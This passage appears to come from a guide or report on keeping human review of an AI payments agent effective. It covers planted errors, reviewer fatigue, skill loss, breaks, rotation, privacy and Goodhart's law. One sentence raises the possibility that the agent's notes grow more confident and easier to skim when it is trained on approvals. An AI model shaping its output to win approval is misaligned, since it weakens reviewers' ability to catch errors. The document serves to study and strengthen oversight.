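Override rates depend on what the organization allows and on reviewers' workload. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to change the result. EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In such an office, a low override rate would be weak evidence that advisers were inattentive. Eticas cites an observation that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's ratings when the pandemic increased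 their work.

Performance targets can weaken review too. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, staff were meant to check the automated debt notices. EDPS reports that many processed the notices without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. If the payments company sees review times fall, it should check whether anyone has started measuring reviewers by payments per hour.

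Planted errors make the log more informative. Suppose the clerk's override rate falls from 5% to 2% over six months. If she still catches the same share of planted errors, the agent has probably improved. If that share has fallen too, she has probably become less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching whether the agent's notes become more confident and easier to skim as reviewers tire, which could happen if its developers train it on approvals.

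None of these methods finds a kind of error that nobody thought to look for. Someone has to pick approved payments at random and check them from scratch to find those errors, as the company does with its low-risk payments. EDPS points out that sampling comes too late for the people or payments already affected. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and using the results in training and in changes to the system.

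### Attention and skill over several months

Reviewers' standards can slip quickly. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw an AI recommendation, with or without an explanation, needed less evidence in their last ten decisions than in their first ten. People who worked without AI, or with evidence but no recommendation, showed no such change. Twenty decisions can't show what happens over a year, but they suggest that the results of a test in a clerk's first week will soon be out of date.

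Reviewers may also lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. It also measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they noticed an AI's mistakes. But a reviewer who can no longer do the task has little basis for judging someone else's answer. The drop appeared within months among doctors who had done thousands of these examinations.

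The company can find out which problem it has by planting the same kinds of timesheet error when the clerk reviews the agent's proposals as usual and when she works out payments herself with the agent switched off. If she catches the errors only when working alone, she still has the skill but is deferring to the agent or not paying attention. If she misses them in both settings, she needs practice or training.

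Working one morning a month without the agent would give the clerk practice and test whether they still catch errors. In three hours, the clerk can process 60 payments at three minutes each. These can be real payments with perhaps six planted errors among them, so the company still gets the work done. Six errors are too few to judge a single month, but a year would yield 72. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on work for the same reason. The colonoscopy result makes such practice more urgent, although it doesn't show that one morning a month is enough.

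The evidence for breaks comes mostly from related fields. European aviation rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes of something else. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only a slight change in mammogram readers' recall rate after long breaks. Breaks are a sensible but still untested proposal for people who oversee AI agents. The company could run a small trial by giving the clerk a break every 40 minutes in alternate weeks and comparing how many planted errors she catches in weeks with and without breaks.

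Rotating reviewers can serve two purposes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between working with and without AI, to keep them alert and maintain their skills. The EDPS describes a proposal by Laux to rotate overseers or limit their terms so that they don't come to share the interests of the organization they oversee. Both have the drawback that a new reviewer may lack knowledge the previous one had. The clerk, for example, knows that the packaging firm has used the same bank for six years, and her replacement doesn't. The company would do better to alternate her between reviewing payments and matching invoices by hand than to bring in someone new every quarter.

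Training can also use the planted errors that reviewers missed. EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. A clerk who sees the timesheet error she missed next to the amount she approved will probably learn more from it than from a general warning about automation.

### Surveillance, and learning to pass the test

One objection to this monitoring, which Mitchell and colleagues concede, is that it is surveillance. This is a serious objection at the payments company, where the log contains every pause and change of mind. A clerk who expects her manager to read the log may stop asking for help or start hurrying on slow days.

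The company can avoid much of this by collecting less. To learn whether its review works, it needs the results of planted errors and the times of decisions, but not recordings of the clerk's screen or every keystroke. It can show each clerk's results only to that clerk, give managers the office total and delete the details after a few months. EDPS (2026) says that oversight should be proportionate to the risk it addresses. By the same principle, planted errors would be easier to justify for changed bank accounts than for monthly phone bills.

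Complete anonymity isn't realistic, though. If one clerk misses nearly every planted error, someone has to help her or give her other work, because suppliers' money is at stake. The company should agree with its staff beforehand on how many misses trigger a response, and the first response should be a break, practice or a better screen. EDPS also argues that an investigation after a failure should examine the alerts, procedures and workload before blaming the operator.

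The other objection is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people work towards it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that it applies to all of their monitoring proposals. Some measures are much easier to satisfy than others, though. The clerk can raise her review time by waiting, her requests for evidence by clicking on documents, and her override rate by refusing a few harmless payments. To catch a planted error, she has to find something wrong with the payment, unless she can tell that the error was planted.

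She might well learn to do that if the company always plants errors on Tuesdays, uses the same invented invoice layout or forgets to give its fake suppliers a payment history. To check for such clues, the company could show a colleague ten planted errors mixed with ten real ones from past audits and ask which are which. A colleague who gets 17 or 18 of the 20 right has found a clue that the clerk could find too.

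Clerks may also warn each other about a test, or become suspicious of every payment in weeks when they expect one. The company should therefore always report the catch rate together with the share of correct payments that reviewers accepted. If the catch rate rises from 60% to 90% while acceptance of correct payments falls from 95% to 76%, reviewers' ability to tell wrong payments from correct ones (d′) hardly increases, from 1.9 to 2.0, and more suppliers will be paid late.

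When reviewers keep missing the same error, the best response may be to change the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, where people study results over time and redesign the AI, the task or the organization. If the clerk misses seven of ten planted timesheet errors, the company can have software compare billed hours with recorded hours on every invoice, leaving her more time for payments that need her judgment.
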